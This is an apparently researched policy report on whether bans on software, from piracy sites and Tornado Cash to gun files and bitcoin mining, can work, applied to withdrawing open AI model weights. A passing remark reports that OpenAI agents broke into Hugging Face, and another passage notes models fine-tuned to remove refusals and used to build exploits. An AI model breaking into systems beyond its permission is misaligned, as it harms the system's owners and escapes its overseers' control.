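Napster, which opened in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. The songs stayed on users' machines, but the company's servers held the index of who had which song. Record companies won a court order against it, and the service closed in July 2001. Its successors did not depend on one company's servers. On the Gnutella network, users' computers searched one another directly, and with BitTorrent, people downloading the same file exchanged pieces of it. In 2005, the Supreme Court confirmed that record companies could still sue businesses that promoted such programs as tools for piracy, but the networks could keep running after those businesses closed.

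Film companies later asked courts to make internet providers block pirate websites. British courts ordered six providers, which together had 98 per cent of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. The pirated films stayed online, and customers could get round a block by using another site or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in a different country.

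*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) measured how people in Britain responded when piracy sites were blocked. Nearly everyone in the country faced the same blocks, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The researchers instead compared people by how often they had visited the sites beforehand, since a block affects daily visitors far more than people who never went there. If heavy users' behaviour changed more than light users' just after a block, and the two had followed similar trends before it, the block was probably the cause. The study had browsing data on 24,620 people for the 2014 blocks, but only averages for ten groups of users for the earlier ones.

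| Block | Visits to blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to paid streaming sites by affected users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site, 2012 | Down 80–95% | Up at torrent sites | No lasting rise |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Down 80–90% | Down at file-hosting sites, no fall at torrent sites | Up 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Down 88% | Down | Up 7–12% |

After The Pirate Bay was blocked, its heaviest users cut their visits to it from 231 a month to 12. Their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103, replacing only about a tenth of the lost visits. But one visit can yield several downloads, and some of the drop would probably have happened without the block, because people selected for unusually heavy use of a site tend to use it less later. Danaher and colleagues concluded that blocking one dominant site merely spreads piracy across others.

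They attribute the later blocks' better results to the trouble of finding and learning to use a new site. Many people know of a second pirate site, but fewer know of a twentieth. If the large blocks had instead worked by frightening people, showing them that the authorities were serious, every kind of piracy should have fallen. In 2013, visits fell only at the file-hosting sites, which some of the blocked sites had linked to.

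Legal viewing rose, but only slightly. In 2014, affected users averaged 2.37 visits a month to paid streaming sites, so an increase of 7 to 12 per cent meant roughly one extra visit per person every four to six months. The blocks also brought in an estimated 44,000 to 60,000 new subscribers, equal to about 2 or 3 per cent of Netflix's British growth over the following year. The 2013 result is less certain because it rests on ten groups, and it is not statistically significant at conventional levels under the strictest test. The study followed users for only three months after each block, so some may have returned to piracy later. The research programme behind it receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, although the researchers say they worked without oversight.

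Better legal services may also explain the difference between the blocks. Netflix reached Britain only in January 2012, four months before The Pirate Bay block, so people who lost a pirate site in 2014 had a more familiar legal alternative. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) complicates the conclusion about single sites. It examined a 2015 police raid that closed MegafilmesHD, then Brazil's most popular pirate site. Among 2,557 Brazilian internet users, those who had used MegafilmesHD increased their visits to similar pirate sites by 20 per cent and to Netflix by 6 per cent. The site had been unusually convenient, with a Portuguese interface and many dubbed or subtitled films. Students and unemployed people were less likely to switch to Netflix, perhaps because they could not afford it.

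A directory like MegafilmesHD usually linked to films on other websites, so it was easier to replace than a site that stored them. When the American authorities closed Megaupload in 2012, huge numbers of pirated files disappeared with it, and studios' digital revenue rose by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent. When the German authorities closed kino.to, which mostly linked to files elsewhere, new directories appeared and legal viewing did not increase. Complete Music Update's *New study says web-blocking drives people from piracy to legit sites* (2024) reports that legal use rose by 8.1 per cent after blocking in India in 2019, 3.1 per cent after blocking there in 2020, and 5.2 per cent after a block in Brazil in 2021. Those blocks also sent more users to pirate sites that remained open.

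Governments and record companies have also pursued the people who download. In 2009 Sweden made it easier to take file sharers to court. Music sales then rose by 36 per cent, but they returned to normal after six months as enforcement slackened. People seem to respond to changes in the chance of being caught.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit standard amounts and later withdraw the same amount to a new account, so an observer cannot tell which deposit paid for which withdrawal. The service consists of programs called smart contracts, which run automatically on Ethereum, a network of thousands of computers that keep a shared record of transactions. In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers gave up their ability to change the main contracts, so even they could not switch them off.

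The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, making it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group. Companies complied almost immediately. GitHub took down the code and suspended several developers' accounts, the company behind a popular digital dollar froze funds held in Tornado Cash's contracts, and the main website went offline. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reposted the code for teaching and research. The Treasury then said Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it.

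Tornado Cash's contracts never stopped running. Ethereum records transactions in batches called blocks, and by November 2022, companies that help assemble them were excluding Tornado Cash transactions from nearly four-fifths of blocks. But one willing block producer is enough to record a transaction, so this only delayed users briefly. If four out of five blocks exclude a transaction, it waits five blocks on average, or about a minute.

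Use of Tornado Cash fell much more than its availability. Deposits dropped by 68 per cent in the 30 days after the sanctions, according to Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency. They later recovered, reaching about $1.9 billion in the first half of 2024, more than in all of 2023, according to Flipside Crypto, another analytics company. The Lazarus Group had switched to a mixer called Sinbad, which the authorities seized in November 2023. By March 2024 the hackers were using Tornado Cash again, according to the analytics company Elliptic. The sanctions had probably deterred law-abiding users for longer than the criminals they targeted.

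In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash contracts that nobody can alter, control or keep others from using. The sanctions law lets the Treasury block foreign "property", and the judges held that such contracts belong to no one. The court based its decision on the wording of that law, so it did not have to decide whether the code was speech. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. The software's developers had less protection. A Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering in 2024, and in August 2025 an American jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

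### Printed guns

In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed published the design files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to remove them, saying that posting them might be an unlicensed export of weapons data. The group complied, but copies were already on The Pirate Bay.

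Defense Distributed sued with a free-speech argument like Bernstein's. The courts refused to suspend the rule during the case, and the appeals court gave more weight to the government's interest in national security. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let the group publish. Several states objected, and a federal judge in Seattle stopped the release. The group's founder, Cody Wilson, responded by selling the files to American customers by post. Since 2020, Commerce Department rules have required a licence to put files online if a printer can use them directly to make a gun.

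After seven years of letters and lawsuits, the files were still easy to find. The legal pressure may have reduced casual downloading, but nobody reliably knows how many people printed a working gun, or how many more would have without the rule. American police recovered roughly 20,000 suspected home-made guns in 2021, about ten times as many as in 2016, but most of these were probably built from kits of partly finished metal and plastic parts. At first, hardware limited what people could do with the files, since the printer used for the first Liberator cost several thousand dollars. By the early 2020s, a hobbyist could buy an adequate printer for a few hundred dollars, and designers had published files for much better guns.

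### Bitcoin mining in China

China targeted the computers used to "mine" bitcoin and did not try to remove the free mining software from the internet. Miners compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to bitcoin's record and earns new coins. To have a realistic chance, they need specialised computers. A typical model in 2021 used about 3.25 kilowatts and was as loud as a vacuum cleaner. A mine with 1,000 of them used as much electricity as a few thousand homes, so an electricity company could easily notice it.

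In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on mining. Several provinces ordered mines to close and power companies to cut them off. In September national regulators banned new mining projects and ordered existing ones to shut down. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research centre, estimates where mining takes place from the internet addresses of miners in large mining groups.

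| Date | China's estimated share of bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

The reported figure of zero was almost certainly wrong. A fifth of the world's mining could not have started up in China within a month, and Cambridge's researchers thought miners had more likely hidden their locations at first and then become less careful. The original drop may also have been smaller than reported, because some miners could have disguised their addresses before the ban. Still, China's share was less than half its level before the crackdown. The ban was therefore far more effective than any order against DeCSS, though it never came close to ending mining in China. Hashrate Index, which publishes data on the mining industry, put the country's share at about 14 per cent in October 2025.

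The ban achieved much less worldwide. Bitcoin's total computing power fell by about half between May and July 2021 but recovered by the end of the year, as miners shipped machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. By January 2022, the United States had the largest share, at 38 per cent. Such a ban may satisfy a government that wants mining off its own electricity grid, but reducing mining worldwide would require other countries to join.

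Enforcing a ban on large equipment also requires that someone willing to act can see the equipment. In 2023 a Chinese court gave Xiao Yi, a former official in Jiangxi province, a life sentence for taking bribes and abusing his power to support a cryptocurrency mining company. Between 2017 and 2020, the company used about a tenth of the electricity in the city where he was party secretary, and he arranged for false statistics to hide it.

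### What separated failure from partial success

| Case | What the rule forbade | Whom the authorities or courts acted against | Availability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Exporting strong encryption without a licence | Programmers and software companies | Free copies abroad from 1991 | Many foreign customers had weak encryption until about 2000 |
| DeCSS | Offering a program that unlocks DVDs | A magazine publisher, later sellers of copying software | Almost unchanged | Unmeasured, but companies could not sell it openly |
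| File sharing | Copying without permission, and services that helped people do it | Napster, pirate sites, internet providers and some users | Other sites and networks remained | Little lasting change after one British block, moderate change after larger ones |
| Tornado Cash | Any use by Americans | Companies serving users, and the developers | The contracts kept running | Deposits down 68% in a month, later recovering |
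| Gun files | Posting files online without a licence | Defense Distributed | Copies stayed online | Unknown |
| Bitcoin mining | Mining in China | Mine owners, through power companies and local officials | The software stayed free | China's share fell by more than half, but mining recovered worldwide |

Files stay available largely because they are small enough to copy easily. A program of 472 characters fits on a T-shirt, and even a film takes only minutes to copy over a fast connection. But using a program can require more than the file. Bitcoin software was as easy to get as DeCSS, yet thousands of Chinese miners shut down or moved because they also needed expensive machines and a lot of electricity. A gun designer needed only a printer, which became cheaper every year. A ban that depends on scarce hardware therefore weakens as the hardware becomes cheaper or more efficient.

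Commercial intermediaries reduced the software's use even when they could not remove it. Internet providers, browser companies and GitHub have assets to lose and lawyers to advise them, so most complied soon after an order. Their compliance affects the many people who use whatever is convenient, but has much less effect on someone willing to scan 6,000 pages. That fits Amodei's objection that a ban on business use would not stop attackers.

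People also give up a banned product more readily when a legal one does the same job. Film viewers could subscribe to Netflix, and the Brazilian users least able to pay for it were among the least likely to switch. People who wanted private payments on Ethereum had few lawful alternatives as good as Tornado Cash, which may help explain why deposits recovered. Foreign users of Netscape could lawfully use only weak encryption, and they complied even though it made them less secure.

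When the public sympathizes with banned software, volunteers help spread it. PGP and DeCSS both became causes for people who did not need the software themselves, and some supporters copied the code because it was forbidden. Chinese bitcoin miners had no comparable movement, but a protest in China would have faced censorship and a government that courts cannot easily restrain. The case therefore cannot show how a similar ban would fare in a democracy.

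Legal protection for code as speech mattered less than its reputation suggests. Courts struck down a rule on that ground only in *Bernstein*, and the appeal ruling in that case was later withdrawn. The Second Circuit accepted that DeCSS was speech but upheld a ban on posting it. Defense Distributed lost its early appeal, and the challenge to the Tornado Cash sanctions succeeded on the meaning of "property". Free-speech claims did make bans slower and more expensive to defend, and the government loosened the encryption rules while it was still fighting one such claim in court. How far this protection extends to model weights is a separate legal question.

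Six well-known cases probably exaggerate how often bans fail, because people remember a protest that puts code on T-shirts more readily than a program that its author withdrew after one letter and nobody reposted. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one factor. The British blocks come closest to isolating one, because the country and method stayed the same while the number of blocked sites changed, but legal alternatives also improved over that period.

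Open models share features with several of these cases. Kimi K3's file is billions of times larger than the shortest DVD-unlocking program, but a home connection of 100 megabits per second could still download its 2.8 terabytes in less than three days. Because of the hardware it needs, running K3 well is more like mining bitcoin, while running a small model on a laptop is closer to running DeCSS.

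## Can an AI model be withdrawn once its weights are public?

No developer can recall published weights. The number of copies that survive a withdrawal depends on how quickly others copied the file and whether anyone cares enough to keep sharing it. The hardware needed to run the model limits how many people can use those copies.

### From upload to private copy

Moonshot put the full weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face on 27 July 2026 for anyone to download, modify and run, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Until then, Moonshot could have cancelled the release, or the Chinese government could have blocked it.

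For a short time after an upload, the developer or the website can delete the file before many people have it. K3 takes about three hours to download at 1 gigabit per second, so a developer that noticed a mistake in the first hour might delete the file before most people had finished downloading it. A data centre with a faster connection could already have a full copy, and a small model takes only a couple of minutes to download.

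The file then spreads to other hosts. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, which carries Moonshot's own description of the model, links to ModelScope, a Chinese website for sharing models. NVIDIA runs K3 on its own service, so customers can use the model without dealing with Moonshot. Each of these companies could delete its copy or stop serving it. An American order would bind Hugging Face and NVIDIA but not ModelScope, so removing K3 from the large hosts would require at least two governments to cooperate.

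A peer-to-peer network such as BitTorrent has no host that the authorities can order to remove a model. The software checks each piece of a file against a fingerprint calculated from the original, so a downloader doesn't have to trust the strangers who supply it. The authorities can pursue individual sharers or block the websites that list the links. But a file stays available only as long as someone with a complete copy keeps a computer connected. Few people will give up more than a terabyte of disk space for a model that nobody asks for, so an unpopular one may disappear without any order.

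Volunteers also publish compressed versions of popular models, often within days. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits, which shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality. A compressed model behaves much like the original but has a different file fingerprint, so a host that automatically blocked exact copies would miss it. The host can still search for the model's name and delete the copies it finds, but the original developer can only ask the host to do so.

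Fine-tuned versions of a model, including those without the original's refusals, are harder to trace because people upload them under new names, and others merge them with a second model or fine-tune them again. Hugging Face lets uploaders state which model they started from, but someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave that out. A host could find related models by comparing their weights, but only among files it can access.

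Developers can try to anticipate how others will modify a model. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it studied how well the model resisted tampering. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological know-how. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, which limited the risk added by the release, but OpenAI still concluded in its report that the release could add new biological capabilities.

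Once a copy of a model is on a private machine, only its holder can stop it from running, unless the police seize the machine. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in its list of findings *Open-weight models* that Z.AI's open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. An attacker who does this with a private copy has no account that Z.AI could close.

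### Models that developers tried to take back

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It sent the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a licence that forbade commercial use. On 3 March an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the weights of all four models, about 235 gigabytes. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page, with the stated aim of saving the company bandwidth.

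Meta asked websites to remove copies of LLaMA's weights. In late March, GitHub published one of Meta's copyright notices, which concerned a program called llama-dl. The program contained no weights but downloaded them from elsewhere. GitHub took it down, and some people who had put LLaMA or its descendants on Hugging Face made their pages private. The BitTorrent copies stayed in circulation. Meta's legal position was also uncertain, because copyright protects human authorship and an algorithm sets the weights. No court settled the question in this case.

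By the time of that notice, other people had already built on the model. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which ran a compressed LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version they had fine-tuned for less than $600 to follow instructions. They soon took their public demonstration offline, citing its cost and weak content filters, but they had published the training data and code, and others had already reproduced the model. Vicuna's developers later released their own LLaMA-based model as a file of differences that users had to add to LLaMA's weights, in order to respect Meta's licence. Because LLaMA had leaked, people without Meta's permission could do this too.

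The takedowns probably affected companies more than hobbyists. A business that built a product on leaked LLaMA risked a lawsuit from Meta, so companies with legal departments had good reason to wait. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies use it commercially, which left little reason to pursue copies of the weaker original. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had written to Meta in June to ask how it had assessed the risks, but the leaked weights could no longer be withdrawn.

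Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and removed it within about a day. They explained that they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output, and promised to republish the model after testing it. Other users had already copied the weights and soon posted them on Hugging Face, and several hosting companies offered the model to their customers. Microsoft had released the largest version under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits redistribution and which the publisher cannot revoke. It therefore could not argue, as Meta could with LLaMA, that people were breaking its terms by sharing the model.

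The withdrawal did stop a third version of WizardLM-2, with 70 billion parameters, from spreading. The team had announced it but had not yet uploaded its weights, so people had no copies to repost.

Withdrawing a model can disrupt software that depends on it, even when copies remain available. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most widely used image models. Programs that downloaded the model from that page stopped working until their users pointed them to another copy. Copies were easy to find, so the deletion inconvenienced developers for a few days but had no visible effect on people making images.

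Some developers do not try to withdraw a leaked model. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model by the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face under the name "miqu". Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He did not demand its removal, but suggested that the uploader might credit the company. Meanwhile, users had converted the compressed file back into a format suitable for fine-tuning and begun making new models from it.

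The largest removal was of image models that depict real people. Civitai is a website where users share image models and small add-on files, many of which let a model draw a particular person. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 models made for deepfakes of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai and mostly of women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that depict real people. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

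That number is evidence that a determined community can preserve a banned collection, but it is far below 35,000. The two counts cover different websites and use different definitions, and others may have stored copies where no journalist looked. Still, many of the add-ons probably became harder to find, because someone who used to search Civitai for a celebrity's name now had to learn where the copies had gone. As a result, casual users may make fewer fake images of victims, even if the files still exist.

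LLaMA and WizardLM-2 were among the best open models of their size when they appeared, so thousands of people wanted them. We can infer little from these cases about a mediocre model that its author deletes after a week, and nobody keeps a list of models that disappeared because no one saved them. A developer that withdraws a dangerous model should not count on people ignoring it, since the danger itself may attract people who want a copy.

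### Blocking a service instead

Blocking a chatbot is different from withdrawing public weights, because the company still runs the model and can change or stop it. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI addressed the privacy concerns. The order worked partly because OpenAI was able to do what the authority asked.

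Many Italians looked for a way round the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared Google searches in Italy with those in other EU countries. On the first working day after the block, Google's index of interest in VPNs, which runs from 0 to 100, was about 52 points higher in Italy than expected without the block. The average rise over the working week was 21 points. The number of Italians using hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides where a user is, rose by about 9 per cent. Searches don't show how many people went on to use a VPN, and the researchers had no daily figures for that. They also note that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers.

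The same study measured the block's effect on programmers, using data on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared four working days before the block with four after it. Users in the other three countries were unaffected and served as a comparison group, which the study of British piracy blocks had lacked.

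They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of Italians' code, although Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project. Less experienced users, who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10 per cent more likely to be productive on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. More experienced users, who had joined earlier, produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues.

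Oddly, beginners did better without the tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of 2023 gave many wrong answers about code that beginners could not easily spot, but they accept that it may just have distracted people. The effect faded within days. Coding tools have improved so much since then that a similar block in 2026 could easily make beginners do worse.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported a more dramatic result, with Italian developers' output falling by around 50 per cent for two working days. This figure covered only releases, which are finished versions of a program offered for download, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4 per cent of these users published a release on an average day, so the share fell to roughly 1.2 per cent. Their total activity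 on GitHub did not change significantly. The 2024 version replaced this paper and used data on more than four times as many people, so the 50 per cent figure is a poor guide to the effect of a ban.

Neither version measured a ban on AI coding tools in general, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also relied on OpenAI's technology, remained available in Italy. A separate study described by Washington University in St. Louis used Italian companies' share prices during the month and concluded that the block had hurt firms' productivity. Share prices reflect what investors expect as well as what workers produce, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

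The 2025 blocks on DeepSeek are closer to the problem of open models, because the company offered both a service and the weights. It published R1 on 20 January under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and share the model. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. In February, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, and South Korea halted new downloads of the app until late April.

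None of these measures applied to the weights, so an Italian company could obey its regulator's order and still run R1 on its own computers. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service the day before the Italian order, and Amazon added it to its own on the day of the order. In February the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had trained to answer questions the Chinese original avoided.

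Blocking the app may still have served its purpose. The authorities in Italy and South Korea were worried about personal data going to a Chinese company, and someone who runs the weights on a private machine sends DeepSeek no data, so the open weights were a lawful alternative to the blocked app, much as Netflix was to pirate sites. But if a government feared what the model itself could do, or flaws hidden in its weights, blocking the app would leave most of the problem in place.

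### How much hardware does a copy need?

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is roughly its number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. According to Moonshot's page on Hugging Face, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company publishes the weights in a 4-bit format. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. A model with 27 billion parameters, such as Google's Gemma 3 27B, takes up 13.5 gigabytes at the same precision.

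| | Kimi K3 | A 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Size at 4 bits per parameter | 1.4 terabytes | 13.5 gigabytes |
| Time to copy at 1 gigabit per second | 3 hours 7 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| Graphics cards with 24 gigabytes needed to hold it | At least 59 | 1 |

Both models are cheap to copy, since even a disk large enough for K3 is an ordinary purchase. Running K3 is harder because a graphics card works quickly only on weights in its own memory, and K3's 1.4 terabytes would fill more than 58 cards with 24 gigabytes each. The smaller model fits on one such card and leaves 10.5 gigabytes free for the user's text and the calculations.

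The figure of 59 cards is a minimum. It leaves no memory for calculations, and SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, notes that Moonshot stores some parts of K3 at higher precision, which makes the real file larger. Home computers usually hold one or two such cards. At 450 watts each, 59 cards would draw about 27 kilowatts at full load, far more than an ordinary household supply is built for. But eight of the bitcoin machines that China tried to shut down draw as much, so an electricity company would have trouble telling someone running K3 privately from a small workshop by power use.

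A user could also run K3 more slowly by keeping its parameters on a fast disk and reading only those needed for each token, the word or piece of a word that it produces next. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, which take up 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A disk that reads 7 gigabytes a second would need more than seven seconds to load them. K3 always reasons at length before it answers, and an answer that took 10,000 tokens, including the reasoning, would need about 20 hours. Keeping frequently used parts in memory would shorten that, but not enough for most purposes. Someone who badly wanted a single answer might wait, but the method would be too slow for an attacker who needed thousands of attempts.

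Even compressed to 2 bits per parameter, K3 would need 30 cards, and its quality would probably suffer more than it does at 4 bits, the precision Moonshot trained it for.

Organisations with money can run K3 much more easily. Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips, according to SemiAnalysis, but that suits a company serving many customers at once. The Hugging Face page lists a Dell server with NVIDIA's B300 chips as compatible. Eight of these chips, with up to 288 gigabytes of memory each, have about 2.3 terabytes in total, enough to hold K3. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a university, a medium-sized company or a successful criminal group could easily afford. Others can rent one by the hour, though the cloud company then knows who is paying and could refuse.

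Withdrawing K3 from its main hosts would therefore still matter to most individuals, who use it through a company's service and could not run it themselves. Withdrawing a 27-billion-parameter model would matter much less, because a gamer with a single suitable graphics card can run it offline without any host, cloud company or electricity supplier noticing.

### How long before a home computer catches up?

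Hardware requirements limit private use of a large model, and so protect the public, only until a smaller model can do the same things. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost less than $2,500. As of late November 2026, this was still Epoch's latest estimate for home hardware. In May 2026, Epoch estimated an average lag of four months for open models of any size.

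In Epoch's data, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, in December 2024. About seven months later, in July 2025, the South Korean company LG published EXAONE 4.0, which scored 74 per cent. Its 32 billion parameters fit on one gaming card after compression, so it can run on a home computer. LG trained this much smaller model separately rather than shrinking o1, whose weights OpenAI never published.

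The estimate is probably too short for practical work. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to benchmarks, so these models may perform worse than their scores suggest on tasks that no benchmark covers. A small model can also store fewer obscure facts, which matters more for planning an attack than for writing an email. The estimate also predates frontier models' gains in 2026, which were largest on long, many-step tasks.

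A more recent forecast is slower. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to software engineers, Osman (2026) predicted that one RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM 5.2 was already behind the best closed models, so the full delay from the frontier to the home would be longer. Osman offered a practitioner's judgement on a single model, while Epoch measured past results on several benchmarks. Neither shows when a home computer will be able to carry out a particular dangerous task.

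Even the slower forecast leaves legislators little time. Most of the SAFE AI Act, for example, would not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it. By then, at Epoch's pace, models running on home computers would have overtaken the best models that existed on the day of the vote, at least on benchmarks. At Osman's pace, they would be close behind. Deleting K3 everywhere would not change that schedule much, because the model that replaces it on a gaming card will be a different one that some developer has yet to train and decide to publish.

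## Does the open-source community depend on a few companies and states for new models?

The claim that banning open models is futile is strongest for models that already exist, such as R1 and Kimi K3, because nobody can recall their weights. A future open model will appear only if someone pays to train it and then chooses to publish the weights, so a government that acted too late to prevent K3's release could still prevent the release of its successor.

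If developers stopped publishing better open models, the best ones available would also fall further behind the best closed models, by about a month every month. Anyone who predicts that restrictions will always fail is therefore also predicting that someone will keep publishing better open models.

### Who publishes weights, and why?

Chinese companies train most of the leading open-weight models, mainly DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, the phone maker Xiaomi, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The best-known publishers elsewhere are Mistral in France and Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia in the United States. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese open models had 41 per cent of downloads in the year to February 2026 and American ones 36.5 per cent. Users had built 151,448 other models on Qwen, far more than on Meta's models.

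Publishing a model can cost its developer revenue, because any company with servers can download the model and sell access to it without paying the developer. Chinese companies have accepted this partly to win foreign users. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, as saying in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". Open weights let Z.ai reach customers who would not send their data to China. Li's "right now" suggests that a company with enough loyal customers might stop publishing its models.

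Other publishers make their money from other products and services. Alibaba rents out computing power, and Nvidia sells the chips that most open models run on. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Meta could afford to give its models away because selling access to them was not its business. An essay in Lawfare compares Chinese open weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to enter foreign telephone markets. The first product is almost free, but customers need other products and services to use it.

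The Chinese government also benefits from open releases. US export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes open release as a way to compensate, since developers around the world improve the models. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warns that American companies could lose the worldwide user base and the power to set technical standards. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), Beijing's bid to lead global AI governance would make little progress without popular models. These are good reasons for Beijing to allow open releases, but they would matter less if the models became useful for attacking China.

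American companies are less dependable suppliers. The Manhattan Institute calls their open releases voluntary one-offs that other developers cannot plan around, and says the leading laboratories withhold even older models, partly because they fear distillation. It proposes letting companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. A letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August also argued for a strong American open ecosystem. Microsoft would profit from such an ecosystem because it rents out the computers on which customers run open models.

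### What do volunteers add?

Volunteers make published models much more useful by fine-tuning and compressing them, and by writing software such as llama.cpp to run them. Much of the optimism about open models comes from this work. The investment firm a16z quotes Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo, who wrote that the open-source community had achieved results "nearly as good as the huge models" on home machines.

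Such results usually start from a model that a company has already trained. Stanford built Alpaca for less than $600 by fine-tuning Meta's smallest LLaMA model, which took three hours on eight chips, or 24 chip-hours. That cost excludes Meta's training of the LLaMA model, which took 82,432 chip-hours, about 3,400 times as many.

More ambitious projects have also started from other companies' models. Prime Intellect, an American start-up that supports open AI development, published INTELLECT-3 in November 2025. It built the model from an unfinished version of a Z.ai model, which it trained for another two months on 512 advanced chips. Z.ai had published both the unfinished and finished versions, and Prime Intellect reported better results than the finished one on mathematics and programming tests. Nous Research, another American developer of open models, based its Hermes 4.3 on a model from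 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

These projects show that outsiders can improve a model considerably after its developer has moved on. If no new weights were released, open models' lag behind the frontier might therefore grow by a little less than a month every month. But fine-tuning has not yet made an old open model match a new frontier model.

### How far behind are open models?

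Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models lag closed ones by an average of four months. It measured the time between a closed model reaching a score on its Capabilities Index and the first open model matching it. The index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, so the delay in a particular skill can be longer than the estimate suggests.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far Chinese open models lag on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Uren, it compared models released in mid-April with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, and found a lag of four to seven months, depending on the measure. The Manhattan Institute reports that the lag was six to ten months in 2025.

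Both estimates came before Moonshot published K3, which Uren considers a significant advance on the April models, so the lag may have shortened. But comparing public release dates makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are, because it leaves out models that companies use only internally. For example, one of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that the company had not yet released.

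*Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) suggested that rising costs and greater secrecy could lengthen the lag between closed and open models. That had not happened by the summer of 2026. Costs did rise, but Chinese companies kept paying them and publishing their models. The short lag therefore reflects these companies' choices and is little evidence of what the open-source community could manage without them.

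### Are the suppliers closing up?

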